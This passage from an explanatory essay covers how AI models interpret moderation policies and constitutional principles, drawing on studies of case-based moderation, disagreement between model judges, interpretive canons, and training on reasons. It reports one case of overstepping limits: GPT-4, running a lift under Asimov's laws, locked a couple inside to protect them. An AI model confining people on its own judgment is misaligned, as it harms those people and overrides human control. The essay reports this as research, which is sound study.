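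The two models' jobs are also less separate than they look, because the content model was trained using the policy model's verdicts. Before any training, the two-model system did hardly better on honest advertisements than the single model (64.94 per cent). Training the policy model on real and invented summaries raised the two-model system's score to 74.75 per cent. The researchers then rewarded the content model whenever its summary led the policy model to the right verdict, and after three rounds the score was 79.25 per cent.

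The content model had apparently learned which details matter under this policy, so it picks out much of what is relevant before the policy model reads the rule. If a summary omits the advertisement's promise of a free trial, the policy model cannot recover that detail, however the policy is worded. The hybrid version of Delphi also depended on a learned system to describe the case.

### Letting past cases vote

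Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, removed the written policy from the decision altogether. Their system, CaseLaw, grades posts about hostility between men and women on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, from safe to high risk. It judges a new post as follows:

1. A trained model called NoteCap picks out the suspicious passages and notes the main claim, the topic and the manner of expression.
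2. A second model turns this description into a list of numbers.
3. The program retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
4. Each retrieved case votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

Each stored case has its own similarity threshold. Suppose a new post has a similarity of 0.85 to two stored cases, one marked "high risk" with a threshold of 0.80 and one marked "safe" with a threshold of 0.90. Only the "high risk" case counts towards the decision. Apart from these thresholds, the method is close to the exemplar formula, and the final step clearly uses no hidden rule.

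To test how well systems adapt, the researchers used a revised policy with new exemptions, which changed the correct labels of 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's models stayed the same, and only the information attached to its stored cases changed. The table gives recall averaged over the four risk levels:

| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% |
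| The same with past cases that keep their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieved cases | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

Here the written policy did much worse than past cases, whereas on Bluesky the two were about equal. Models here had to separate four degrees of hostility on a single subject, while on Bluesky they had to tell safe posts from unsafe ones. Such fine distinctions may be easier to show with examples than to describe in a policy. CaseLaw also had thousands of cases available, while each Bluesky prompt had about a hundred.

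CaseLaw adapted so well partly because expert moderators had already done the hard work of deciding which posts in its library the new exemptions covered. It could then use their labels to classify new posts by similarity.

NoteCap and the similarity measure handle the rest of the recognition. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, the system recognised 88.0 per cent of the safe ones when it compared NoteCap's descriptions, but only 68.8 per cent when it compared the original text. The library also contains a written reason for each past decision, but these reasons don't affect the vote. CaseLaw therefore can't discount a precedent that looks similar but whose reasoning doesn't apply, as a lawyer might argue it should.

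### One principle, several readings

Models given the same policy sometimes interpret it differently. When a Bluesky post insulted Christ in crude terms, Gemma 4 classified it as intolerance because it attacked Christian beliefs, while Qwen3.5 classified it as rude because of the language. When the two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules.

When the models disagreed about a post, Majumdar and colleagues had two people decide which model was right. The two people's agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people had originally judged whether posts were safe or unsafe, agreement was 0.81. This is roughly what Hart would have expected, since the posts on which the models disagree are more likely to lie at the margin of a rule.

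*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies broader principles, which leave even more room for interpretation. It begins with an exchange in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. When told of a deadly epidemic outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

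For their main experiments, the researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude. Five models from 2024 and 2025 then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in over 85 per cent of conversations.

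Only some of this disagreement comes from open texture. Many of the conversations probably had nothing to do with the principle. It is hard to say whether advice on a spreadsheet indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, more because the question is an odd one to ask about such advice than because the case is borderline.

### Narrowing the spread

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which for two possible verdicts is

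−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of judges who find that the response complies. It is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

One way to reduce disagreement between the models was to give them a canon of the kind courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or reading them broadly in light of their purpose. For the five most disputed principles, the researchers tried twelve canons in turn, giving all five models the same one each time. The models usually disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no canon. Many canons reduced disagreement over the principle about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the principle about humanity's benefit.

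Canons can't remove all disagreement because, as Hart pointed out, they are general rules that also need interpreting. Two models that both interpret a principle by its purpose can still identify different purposes.

The other remedy was to change the wording. For this, a single model judged each response twelve times, once under each canon, while another model proposed revisions that would bring the verdicts closer together. These are three of the results, with the principles shortened:

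| Original demand | Revised demand | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The first revision worked because it settled cases like a recipe for soup. The recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so a literal reader could find that it breaks the original principle. It clearly doesn't promote torture either, so everyone can accept it under the revised principle.

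But the revision also removes a duty. A response that describes torture with indifference might satisfy the new principle even though it breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but that may not hold for the conversations that matter most, even if it holds for ordinary ones. Entropy can't detect such a change because it measures whether readers agree, and they can all agree on a meaning the author didn't intend.

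### What judges do at the margin

Judges have to reach a verdict even when no rule settles the case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares their position with that of AI models. Past decisions guide a judge much as training data guide a model, and both have to extend the pattern to a new case. Sometimes several extensions fit the past cases equally well, just as many functions can fit three observations on nineteen numbers.

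Caputo draws on two theories of what judges should do then. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should look for the principles that both fit the past decisions and justify them best. Caputo connects this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having one model judge responses by written principles and using its verdicts to train another. Cass Sunstein instead emphasised reasoning by analogy. He held that judges can often agree that two cases deserve the same result without agreeing on a general theory of why.

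Sunstein's theory is closer to a proposal by University of Washington researchers to align models with a collection of cases. Legal experts consider a question, such as one about a mobile game company's strategy, and explain which details would change their answer, such as whether many of the players are children. A language model then varies these details to create new cases, and members of the public judge the responses. When Caputo described the method, nobody had yet used it to train a language model.

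Caputo argues that guiding behaviour by rules always involves some vagueness. When a rule specifies less, more of each decision depends on what the model has already learned. In one early experiment, a constitution that told a model only to do what was good for humanity worked surprisingly well. But the model had to fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, and its developers could not easily predict how it would do so.

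The comparison with judges is helpful but limited. Dworkin's judge has to defend her choice between two readings of the past, and a higher court can overrule her. A network's inductive bias also selects one way of extending its training data, but it produces no reason for the selection. As He and colleagues point out, the usual methods of training models on written principles include nothing like an appeal court to review how a model interpreted those principles.

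### Training on reasons

Developers can also train a model on explanations instead of putting them in the prompt. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its behaviour on that test, but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas generalised better, and reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why, also helped.

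Good advice on a dilemma usually includes reasons, so the model may have learned considerations that apply well beyond its training cases. It may also have benefited from seeing a wider range of situations. The results do not show which mattered more, and even if the model did learn the reasons, nobody can tell which of them produced a particular verdict just by inspecting its weights.
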